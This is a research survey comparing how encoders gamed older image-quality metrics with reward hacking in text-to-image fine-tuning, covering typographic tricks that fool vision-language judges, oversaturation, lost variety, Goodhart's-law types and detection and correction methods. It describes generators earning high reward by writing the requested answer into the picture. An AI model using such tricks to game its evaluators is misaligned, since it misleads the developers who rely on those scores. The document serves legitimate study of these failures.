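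The training method, DDPO, used LLaVA's scores but not its gradient, so the generator found this trick by trial and error. The lettering didn't have to be spelled correctly. Black and colleagues call the trick a typographic attack, a term from earlier research on CLIP, which can also recognise some written words. The weakness is therefore older than language-model judges, but it undermines the skills, such as counting, that developers use these judges for.

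Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, ran into the same problem without training the generator. Their method steers the generator towards a high reward while it makes a picture. To get a clock showing exactly 4:45, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge and asked it whether the clock was showing 4:45. One of the resulting pictures simply had "4:45" written on the clock face, and the judge gave it a high score.

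A longer question that ruled out such tricks worked only when there were few of them to list. Splitting the question into three was more robust. The researchers asked whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9 and whether the second hand pointed at 12, then added up the answers. This also helps with flat scores. Clocks at 4:40 and 9:10 both fail the original question, but if both second hands are at 12, the first clock satisfies two of the new questions and the second satisfies one.

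Black et al. and Sabour et al. describe examples of the exploit but don't count how often it occurred. Hwang, Lee et al. (2025) tested the weakness systematically in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They took 500 generated pictures that people had rated for how well they matched their prompts, and altered them in ways that should not improve the match, such as brightening them, drawing boxes around objects or adding the words "Reference Image". Eight multimodal models then rated the original and altered versions.

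Writing the whole prompt across the picture was the most consistently effective change. It raised the scores from all eight judges for every type of picture, from animals to indoor scenes. Larger models were not reliably safer, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes resisted the changes better than GPT-4o. Warnings in the judge's instructions helped only partly. Judges that chose between two pictures were also vulnerable, so using win rates does not protect against text written on the picture.

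These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal judges, still includes a test in which the query or its keywords are written on the image. Generators have also become much better at writing legibly, which should make the exploit easier to find.

### Style, obvious objects and impossible shapes

Other exploits don't depend on reading text. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching LLaVA's descriptions, nearly all of them became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that animals riding bikes and washing dishes mostly appeared as cartoons in the generator's original training data.

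Ban and colleagues saw a drift in the opposite direction. They combined their preference scorer with a judge that answers a checklist of questions about each picture, then examined 205 failures of the resulting model. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had asked for and a photographic look where the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The garbled text probably isn't the same trick as the turtles, because the researchers don't report that it spelled out anything from the prompt.

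Models can also game the checklist. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preferences and a checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table, which is easier for the judge to recognise than a horse made of steam. When FLUX.2-dev was trained on the checklist alone, its images lost detail and beat the untuned model's in only 36.6% of the comparisons judged by Gemini.

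Language-model judges also miss impossible shapes. Hong and colleagues compared scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed picture and one without such flaws. None of the three existing language-model judges did better than ImageReward, partly because UnifiedReward and the alignment judge often gave both pictures the same score.

The evidence therefore supports using a stronger judge to check what a picture shows, because it can avoid rewarding a generator for drawing the right objects in the wrong relation. It doesn't show that making a judge larger removes its style biases or helps it notice distorted bodies. And because the judge can read, a generator can sometimes earn the reward by writing the answer in the picture, which wouldn't improve its score on a metric like NIQE.

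## Do gamed metrics and hacked reward models fail for the same reasons?

Gamed metrics and hacked reward models fail for mostly the same reasons when optimisation damages individual pictures. Encoders, restoration networks and text-to-image models all raise their scores through a few weaknesses that the scorers share. But some text-to-image failures, such as writing the answer into the picture or drawing nearly the same face for every prompt, have no real counterpart in video encoding.

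### A score made of quality and error

How much harm a flawed score does depends on the kind of error it contains. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and someone keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from that distribution averages 3.24. The score is the sum of quality and error, so its standard deviation is √2, and the highest of 1,000 scores averages √2 · 3.24, or about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the picture with the highest score has an average quality of about 2.3.

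Choosing by quality itself would give 3.24, so the error removes about 30% of the possible gain. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, and the quality of the chosen candidate keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

This result depends on large errors being very rare. With normal errors, a picture with a quality of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as common as one with a quality of 0 and an error of 4.6, so a score of 4.6 is good evidence of quality. If large errors instead follow a power law, with frequency proportional to 1/error⁴, then among pictures that score 200, a quality near 0 is 7.1 times as common as a quality near 2, compared with 7.4 times among all pictures. A score of 200 is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and the top-scoring picture from a huge number of candidates is hardly better than a random one.

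El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed several distributions of this kind. In one, quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error followed a power law. As they kept a smaller share of the top-scoring candidates, average quality rose, then dropped sharply, and finally returned to 0.5, the average without selection. Yet the correlation between score and quality over all candidates was above 0.9999.

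A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the model it started as. However, the reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so heavy tails may not be the usual explanation for reward hacking.

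Optimisation can also change pictures instead of choosing among them. Suppose that each unit of added saturation increases the error by 3 and reduces quality by 1, so the score rises by 2. Adding 2.3 units to the picture chosen earlier raises its score from 4.6 to 9.2 and lowers its quality to zero. More saturation makes it worse than an average picture. This can happen even if none of the original 1,000 candidates was oversaturated.

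Some errors in a score do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so an imperfect score doesn't by itself make quality peak and then fall.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

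The example with normal errors is *regressional*, meaning that choosing by a noisy measure also selects for noise. This affects every imperfect scorer, old or new. It is the easiest type to allow for, because someone who knows the size of the errors can predict the shortfall. In the example, halving the score gives the expected quality but doesn't improve the choice.

In the *extremal* type, optimisation reaches a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sharpening pushes VMAF's features above 1, where its regression probably had few training examples. Similarly, a text-to-image model in training can produce pictures unlike any in the human comparisons used to train its preference scorer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply.

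The *causal* type occurs when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. Similarly, the misspelled "six" on the turtle picture raised the score without bringing the number of turtles closer to six.

In the *adversarial* type, someone with different goals exploits the measure, such as a company that tunes its encoder to win a VMAF comparison. The text-to-image models in the experiments described so far have no such goal, although a developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard might.

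The types of failure can overlap. Skilled photographers may tend to produce vivid pictures, so a scorer could learn to reward vividness. Raising a poor picture's score by adding saturation would then be a causal failure, and adding more saturation than any rated picture had would make it an extremal failure as well.

### Curves of true against proxy reward

The best-known measurements of how quality changes as optimisation increases come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised text to score well on the smaller models, and used the large one to check the results.

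They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. Keeping the best of n answers has a divergence of about log n − 1, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

R = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, or roughly the best of 1,400 answers, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

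If a proxy reward model's errors were all normally distributed and independent of quality, optimising against it would never lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline they observed mainly to extremal failures, in which the optimised text differs too much from the proxy's training data. The β term in their formula, which represents the decline, was smaller for larger proxy models.

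Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a similar formula for very gentle optimisation, again on text:

human gain ≈ A · d + B · d²

A depends on the correlation between score and human ratings. B depends on other details of their relationship, including whether people rate the highest-scoring items as highly as the overall trend suggests. Two scorers with the same correlation can therefore have different values of B, so the gain can level off much earlier for one than for the other. In the example with normal errors, A is 1 and B is 0, so quality rises steadily with d.

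The published curves for image models are less conclusive, because they use another automatic scorer in place of people. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor and plotted ImageReward against the training reward. They also trained on HPS v2 and checked with PickScore, and vice versa. They interpreted a fall or a slow rise in the checking score as over-optimisation, and found more of it with two existing training methods than with their own. *PRDP* (2024) also reports over-optimisation of the aesthetic predictor, using HPS v2 and PickScore as checks.

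PickScore and HPS are both built on CLIP, so they may share errors. If both reward the same fault, optimizing for one can keep raising the other after people would have noticed the images getting worse.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) left the generator, FLUX.1-dev, unchanged and kept the best of about 96 pictures for each prompt. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the chosen pictures from 0 to 100.

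| Scorer used to choose | Aesthetic predictor | CLIPScore | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.1 |

Choosing images by the aesthetic predictor slightly lowered CLIPScore, and choosing them by CLIPScore slightly lowered the aesthetic score, but Gemini's rating rose in every case. This looks like the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Training on the same kinds of score has had much worse results. Some models produced drawings instead of photographs, and some could no longer reliably draw a single requested object. Ma and colleagues explain that their method only selects from images the generator could already make, while training changes what it makes.

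### Four causes compared

The table compares four causes of failure in the older metrics with their closest counterparts in text-to-image tuning.

| Cause | Older metrics | Text-to-image rewards | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped credit for contrast or colour | VMAF scored sharpened video above the original | Training on HPS oversaturated pictures | Moderate |
| Information the scorer discards | GMSD ignores overall brightness | An object detector barely reacts to misshapen objects | Strong |
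| Sharp gradients | Nearly invisible changes raised no-reference scores | Following the reward's gradient can raise it without improving the picture | Partial |
| Ratings gathered on unlike images | Rating databases lacked the output of newer networks | Preference scorers receive pictures unlike those people compared | Strong |

In contrast and colour, the images produced by gaming metrics and hacking reward models resemble each other more than the mechanisms behind them do. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as effects of tuning on PickScore or HPS, and an engineer who had tuned an encoder for VMAF would recognise at least the first. But VMAF's higher scores for extra contrast follow from its formula. Ding and colleagues describe VIF, one of VMAF's components, as distinctive because it can handle a processed picture that looks better than the original.

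HPS learned its scoring from people's choices, so its weakness is harder to locate. One test would be to increase the saturation of a set of pictures step by step and see whether their HPS scores keep rising after people's ratings start to fall. If they did, HPS's failure would closely match those of the gamed metrics.

A test by Hong and colleagues gives more direct evidence on discarded information. Across 202 pairs of flawed and clean pictures, the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and the alignment judge did so in 149. These ties resemble the failures in Ding and colleagues' recovery test, although some of the judge's ties may instead occur because its scores level off near the top of the scale.

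*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to sharp gradients, which lead a generator to make small changes to the picture that greatly increase the reward without improving the picture. Sharp gradients also make older learned metrics easy to attack, and many reward models use the same kind of network as those metrics. However, reinforcement learning has led to reward hacking without using the scorer's gradient, so sharp gradients can make the problem worse but aren't necessary for it.

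Both fields also train scorers on one kind of image and then use them on another. Ding and colleagues warn that researchers have reused the same rating databases so heavily that metrics may overfit to them and do poorly on new distortions. Similarly, He and colleagues consider ImageReward, UnifiedReward and HPSv3 accurate only within the range of their training data.

More data helps, but perhaps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward any method can gain from a given number of comparisons. The limit grows roughly with

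√(min(K, log M))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Their experiments on text, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this closely. If it also holds for images and K is large enough, going from ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons to the five million Arena votes used by Ban and colleagues would raise the limit by only about 14%. Allowing a larger divergence without more data would not raise it at all once K exceeds log M.

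In at least one case, the older metric and the reward model are the same network. MANIQA is one of the no-reference metrics in the NTIRE super-resolution score. Hong and colleagues also list it as the image-quality reward in AR-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image generators, alongside HPS, CLIP and a language model's judgement of realism.

In Hong and colleagues' test, MANIQA gave the higher score to the picture without artefacts in only 80 of the 202 pairs, which is worse than guessing. A hand with six fingers can be sharp, so a metric that mainly responds to blur and noise wouldn't lower its score for the extra finger. Models trained on MANIQA inherit its existing weaknesses, and generated pictures also contain faults that ordinary compressed photographs don't have.

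### No original picture

A full-reference metric compares an output with the original, which gives optimisation a fixed target. In text-to-image generation, thousands of pictures can fit the same prompt, and a preference score has no natural maximum, so training can keep raising it indefinitely.

Netflix's cap on VMAF also requires the original video. A prompt such as "a wolf in the snow" doesn't specify the right amount of contrast, so reward models can't use the same cap without some other reference.

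This difference is smaller for no-reference metrics, which don't use an original either. Contests that included NIQE, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA in their scores are therefore a closer precedent for reward hacking than VMAF is. Even in these contests, the small input picture determines the rough content of the output. The winner of the 2025 perceptual track gained its whole lead from no-reference metrics, but it still had to enlarge the picture it was given.

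A good starting point can partly substitute for an original image, as the JPEG copy did in Ding and colleagues' recovery test. Training a text-to-image model likewise starts from a generator that already makes good pictures, and this generator supplies information missing from the reward. But the reward alone doesn't keep the model near that starting point.

### Changing what the picture shows

An encoder's output has to show the same scene as its input. If the encoder replaced a turtle with the word "turtle", any of the usual full-reference metrics would register a large error. A text-to-image model, however, can change the subject, the style or the people in a picture and still raise its score.

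Some of these changes exploit the link between picture and prompt. A model can write the requested number in the picture, or add a solid wooden horse when the prompt asks for a horse made of steam. Other changes are possible because some scorers, such as the aesthetic predictor, ignore the prompt. The older metrics also discarded information, but they never received a prompt describing what the user wanted.

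The shift towards White faces under HPS and ImageReward has no obvious precedent in the older work either. A sharpening filter can make a face look harsher, but the image still shows the same person.

### Loss of variety

A score of one picture can't show that a model has drawn almost the same face a hundred times. Maximising the average reward can remove variety even when every individual score is accurate. This loss of variety therefore has a different cause from the four in the table, which are all faults in how a scorer rates individual pictures.

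Some variety can disappear even without training. Ma and colleagues also tested their selection method on generators that draw a named category of object, using image classifiers as scorers. The chosen pictures became less varied as the number of candidates grew. They point out that the classifiers score each picture separately, so the scores don't measure the variety of the whole set.

Research on perceptual quality metrics did have a theory that covers outputs becoming too similar, since Blau and Michaeli's definition of perceptual quality compares whole collections of pictures. In practice, an encoder or a super-resolution network produces varied outputs because its inputs vary. A text-to-image model doesn't get that variety when many users enter similar prompts.

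### More pressure on the score

Selection raises a score slowly. In the example with normally distributed errors, going from 1,000 to a million candidates raises the best score only from 4.6 to about 6.9. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the result of the previous one and can keep moving in the same direction.

When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with DDPO, using 100 updates per round of pictures instead of two made it reach high rewards sooner but worsened over-optimisation. The reward model was the same in both cases, so its weaknesses alone don't determine how much damage occurs.

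An encoder's filter has only two or three settings, so results from such filters probably understate how much a text-to-image model can exploit the same metric. Networks trained directly on metrics are better precedents. When Fingscheidt and colleagues retrained decoders on VMAF NEG, a version of VMAF that had resisted simple filters fairly well, the pictures filled with lines or checkerboards.

The extra pressure a text-to-image model applies is hard to quantify. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach a similar result, partly because a model can change in ways that don't affect the reward. Two models with the same divergence can therefore have exploited their scorers to very different degrees.

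## Which ways of detecting gamed scores carried over?

Text-to-image researchers use most of the checks developed for perceptual metrics, but their reference lists suggest that they mostly came up with them independently. They don't seem to have tested image preference scorers with maximum differentiation, which uses each of two scorers to find the other's errors. That method has been carried over from image metrics to reward models for text, partly by the same researchers.

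### Maximum differentiation

Even thousands of rated pictures cover almost none of the images an optimiser could produce. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, therefore had a computer create the pictures on which two metrics disagree most. (The method is unrelated to the metric called MAD.)

Their simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. One model measures contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. A square of 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1 and 0.1. If people clearly see more contrast in the first, the difference model is wrong. A second pair, with equal ratios but very unequal differences, tests the ratio model in the same way.

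For photographs, the search follows gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the metric to hold fixed and g₂ the gradient of the metric to push. Moving along g₂ would usually change both metrics, so the method first removes the part of g₂ that lies along g₁:

g = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁)] · g₁

The method changes a picture by a small step that raises its score on the second metric, then corrects the picture to return the first metric to its starting value. Repeating this gives a picture with a very high score on the second metric, and stepping the other way gives one with a very low score. People then compare the two pictures. If they easily see a difference in quality, the first metric has failed, because it gave both pictures the same score.

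Wang and Simoncelli compared squared error with SSIM. They added ten strengths of noise to ten photographs and made two pairs from each result, one with equal squared error and one with equal SSIM. Five people, including one of the authors, judged the 200 pairs. At low noise they could only guess. At medium and high noise they told the two pictures apart much more reliably in the equal-error pairs than in the equal-SSIM pairs, so SSIM was the better metric in this test. SSIM still failed in places, as in one heavily distorted example where two pictures had the same SSIM but one had glaring local damage.

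The method can prove that a metric is wrong, but it can't prove that one is right. It also needs both metrics' gradients, and the pictures it creates can be so unnatural that a metric's failures on them are weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use.

In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems by searching a large pool of existing pictures. One metric, the defender, sorts the pool into quality levels. Within each level, another metric, the attacker, picks the two pictures it scores furthest apart. If people see a clear difference in the direction the attacker's scores predict, the defender was wrong to put the pictures at the same level, but if the two look equally good, the defender has passed the test.

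Thirty-one people judged 16 · 15 · 6 = 1,440 pairs of pictures, which came from comparing each of 16 metrics with the other 15 at six quality levels on a pool of 99,624 pictures. Enlarging the pool would not give people more pairs to judge. MS-SSIM did best. Metrics trained on human ratings generally did badly, although they had excelled on the small standard databases.

The competition depends on a large and varied pool of pictures. When the researchers repeated it on a database of 896 pictures, the new ranking of the metrics as attackers correlated with the original at only 0.62, and the ranking as defenders at 0.73.

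### From image metrics to reward models

Designers of no-reference metrics still use the group version, as in *SHAMISA* (2026). *GMC-IQA* (2024) ran it against MANIQA, and *HIFC-IQA* (2026) ran it against CLIP-IQA, two older metrics that have also served as rewards. Both papers report that the new metric exposed errors in the older one. This is weak evidence that the new metrics are better, because their designers chose the opponents and the example pairs, but it does show that the method can find errors in the kind of network now used for rewards.

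Ma, Duanmu and colleagues had also tested four models of image aesthetics, an application Wang and Simoncelli had suggested in 2008. But the next application was to text. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) used the idea to choose test questions for eight language models. Luo, Cao and colleagues then applied it to ten reward models for text in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026). They cite Wang and Simoncelli, and one of their corresponding authors, Keyan Ding, had led the comparison of 44 networks trained on image metrics.

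They collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two reward models A and B, they then chose the ten pairs of answers with the largest value of

|[A(first) − A(second)] − [B(first) − B(second)]|

If A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the value is (0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.3), or 1.2. The 45 combinations of reward models produced 450 disputed pairs. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, not people, decided which answer in each pair was better.

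The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs and the worst on 24.9%. In each disputed pair, two reward models prefer opposite answers and exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the average over all the models has to be about 50%. The worst model's score therefore doesn't mean that it misjudges three-quarters of ordinary pairs, and it had done much better on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with fixed questions. Because Claude, a language model, made every decision, the ranking also reflects how closely each reward model's preferences match Claude's.

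There seems to be no published competition of this kind between image preference scorers, although one would be easy to run. Optimizing the images with gradients would probably produce the nearly invisible patterns that fool learned metrics. It would be more informative to search a pool of images from tuned and untuned generators for pairs with equal PickScores but very different HPS scores, then ask people which image in each pair they prefer.

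### Grids of held-out scores

Ding and colleagues scored each of their 44 networks with every metric, not only the one it was trained on. Papers on text-to-image tuning often contain a similar grid, with a row for each training reward and a column for each checking score. Hong and colleagues use one, as do Chen and colleagues, but neither paper cites the earlier grid. Machine learning researchers routinely check a model on something it was not trained on, so neither group needed to borrow the idea.

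A grid can reveal gaming when the training score rises and the others fall. It can miss gaming when the checking score has the same faults as the training score. Suppose that

training score = quality + shared error + its own error

checking score = quality + shared error + its own error

and that all these parts are independent and vary equally. Someone keeps the best of 1,000 pictures by training score. Its training score is on average √3 · 3.24, or 5.6, above the mean, and a third of this, about 1.9, comes from each part. The checking score rises by quality plus shared error, or about 3.7, which is twice the real gain. If further training raises the shared error and lowers quality by the same amount, the checking score doesn't move at all.

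HPS, PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor may share errors because all three rely on CLIP. ImageReward uses a different network, BLIP, but was trained on the same kind of human choices as HPS and PickScore.

A held-out metric can miss gaming even when it uses a different network from the reward model. When Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX on HPS with Flow-GRPO, ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703, and Q-Align, a quality scorer built on a multimodal language model, rose from 4.922 to 4.969. With only those two as held-out metrics, the run would have looked like a success, even though the model lost variety and scored lower on GenEval. CLIP similarity between the images and their prompts did fall in the same run, even though HPS is itself a version of CLIP. It is therefore hard to tell from a scorer's design whether it will catch a particular problem, so using many different metrics is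 safer than relying on one or two.

A grid can also show how much a scorer overrates pictures chosen with it. In an experiment in *ImageReward*, three scorers each picked the best of 64 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. People then compared the chosen pictures with the model's ordinary output.

| Scorer used to choose | Average ImageReward score | People preferred the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
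| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% |

Choosing images with ImageReward instead of PickScore nearly doubled the ImageReward score, but only about one more person in a hundred preferred the results. Pictures from codecs trained on MS-SSIM also looked worse than you would expect from their MS-SSIM scores.

### Human ratings of optimised pictures

CLIC, an annual contest for learned compression that began in 2018, keeps its tests of metrics up to date by building them from the codecs that teams submit. People compare the pictures these codecs produce, and a separate track tests new metrics against these human judgements. CLIC's *CFP*, or call for papers, set out this arrangement for 2021. Ballé (2024), in *Perceptual track submissions open*, announced test sets made the same way for images and video.

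New metrics therefore have to work on the artefacts of the latest codecs, including codecs trained on older metrics. MS-SSIM has done badly under these conditions. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that MS-SSIM's ranking of the 2020 codecs correlated at only 0.21 with people's ranking, against 0.85 for LPIPS (ignoring the sign, because a lower LPIPS is better). PSNR's correlation was slightly negative. According to *Idempotence and Perceptual Image Compression* (2024), the codec that people ranked first of 23 in 2021 came 21st on MS-SSIM.

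Metrics did better on the 2022 video codecs, where VMAF's rank correlation with opinion scores was 0.86 and MS-SSIM's was 0.79. In *Learned Image Compression and Perceptual Metric Challenge*, Versari, Cutler and Johnston (2022) still considered the existing metrics inadequate for ranking learned codecs. *Full Reference Video Quality Assessment for Machine Learning-Based Video Codecs* (2023) reused the contest's 810 clips to test video metrics.

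In the 2022 image contest, the organisers also checked their raters by secretly including the original picture as one of the two choices in one question in ten. They discarded any session in which the rater got fewer than 80% of these questions right.

NTIRE's metric contests followed the same principle. *NTIRE 2021 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* describes 753,000 new judgements on 3,300 pictures, all produced by algorithms designed to make realistic-looking results.

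The nearest counterpart for text-to-image rewards is the TIA2 benchmark from *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024). It uses 27,500 pictures for 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt. The table shows how often a scorer scored a matching picture above a non-matching one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

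| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting objects | Two objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67% | 60% | 72% |
| BLIP-2 | 68% | 57% | 61% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 66% | 77% |
| PickScore | 75% | 73% | 79% |

All of TIA2's pictures came from untuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, so it can show how scorers rank ordinary pictures but not which faults a generator would develop if it were trained on those scorers. Kim and colleagues ran into this limit when they used TIA2 to adjust a corrected reward and tuned the generator on it. Three people judged 60 sets of the results. With reinforcement learning, the pictures matched their prompts much better but lost some image quality, which became clear only when people saw the tuned model's pictures. The researchers suspect that quality fell because TIA2's labellers had mainly judged how well pictures matched their prompts.

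Kim and colleagues cite the work on over-optimised language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but not CLIC or the research on perceptual metrics. Hong and colleagues cite the same language-model work, but not maximum differentiation or the comparison by Ding and colleagues. These text-to-image researchers therefore seem to have got the idea that optimisation can ruin a score from work on language models, although engineers working on images had met the problem earlier.

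Text-to-image researchers now have far more human judgements than TIA2 contains. The Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. Like CLIC, Arena keeps collecting judgements on new systems. But Ban and colleagues trained their scorer on the votes and used language models to judge their tuned generators. Chen and colleagues used people for the final comparison, with 20 raters and 100 prompts.

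Codec researchers tend to run larger human tests. Tatwawadi and colleagues used CLIC's method for their comparison of about 75,000 pairs. *VLIC* (2025) extends this practice to the newer kind of reward. It tunes an image compressor on the judgements of vision-language models, then checks the result against about 20,000 pairwise human ratings.

### Pairs built around one fault

A general test can miss a specific weakness, so researchers also make images that test for one weakness at a time. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* introduces a metric called PIM and compares it with older metrics in two such tests. Shifting the reference image by two pixels, which people would hardly notice, lowered MS-SSIM's agreement with human choices by more than seven percentage points but barely affected LPIPS's.

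The other test added artificial fog and calculated how much random noise would change each metric's score by the same amount. That amount of noise was lower for LPIPS than for MS-SSIM or PIM, although even light fog is easy to see. LPIPS may be less sensitive to fog because it uses a network trained to recognise objects, which has to recognise a dog in fog as well as in sunshine.

Hong and colleagues test for distorted objects in a similar way, using 202 pairs of flawed and clean pictures, though their paper doesn't cite these precedents. The pictures in each pair share a prompt, and a tie counts as half right in the accuracy score.

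| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing on this test, while the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA tended to give the flawed picture the higher score.

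The accuracy figures treat a tie and a guess as equally bad, but the two have different effects in training. A tie doesn't push the generator toward either picture, whereas a wrong answer rewards the fault. UnifiedReward was right on 78% of the pairs it didn't tie, compared with 68% for ImageReward, so it may be the safer reward despite its lower accuracy.

This test isolates the fault less cleanly than the fog test. The two pictures in a pair are generated separately, so the flawed one may also be sharper or more colourful, and a scorer may prefer it for that reason. Editing a sixth finger into a good picture would avoid this problem.

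### Measuring a set of pictures

None of these checks detects a model that draws the same attractive face for every prompt. Codec researchers do have measures for whole sets of pictures, such as FID, which compares the features of a set of outputs with those of real photographs. They use FID to measure realism, and the codec that people ranked first in CLIC 2021 also had the best FID. But they never needed a test for lost variety, because their codecs take varied photographs as input.

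Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench for this purpose. Its 3,200 prompts ask for specific kinds of variety, with 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and tone. The prompts for faces, for instance, combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features such as arched eyebrows. The benchmark then measures each kind of variety separately:

- For faces, a recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces.
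- For styles, the benchmark finds the real painting closest in style to each picture. It then estimates how many different paintings the model would eventually match, relative to the number that a set of real paintings would match.
- For layouts, it compares pictures made from the same prompt and subtracts the average overlap between their objects from 1.
- For tone, it adds the standard deviations of the pictures' saturation, brightness and contrast.

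If three pictures have brightness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their standard deviation is 0.24. If tuning changes the values to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, the standard deviation drops to 0.04, even though each picture may look fine by itself. Chen and colleagues took the style measure from recent work on the diversity of generative models. They don't cite Blau and Michaeli, whose definition of perceptual quality also compares whole collections of pictures.

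These measures also have flaws. A model that made bright pictures for every dark prompt and dark pictures for every bright one would get the same tone score as a model that followed the instructions. The layout measure divides the overlap between two pictures by the larger of their object counts. If one picture has the requested three boats and another has six, their similarity can be at most 3/6, so drawing the wrong number of boats can raise the score for variety. The layout measure also uses Grounding DINO to find the objects, so it isn't an independent check on a generator trained with Grounding DINO as its reward.

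## Which corrections carried over, and how well do they work?

Most repairs to the older metrics now have a counterpart in text-to-image tuning, but few carried over directly, because the researchers mostly cite work on reinforcement learning, language models and attacks on image classifiers. Some corrections change the score, while others only limit how far training can move the generator, which slows gaming but doesn't remove the faults that make it possible.

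### Charging for drift

The most common correction is the KL penalty. Training with it maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original model makes picture x, and p(x) is the probability that the tuned model makes it. The KL term is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the tuned model's pictures, and β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of drift.

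Suppose a tenth of the original model's pictures have a glossy style that scores 1, and all the others score 0. The average reward then equals the share of glossy pictures. An ideally trained model would end up like this:

| Weight β | Share of glossy pictures | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

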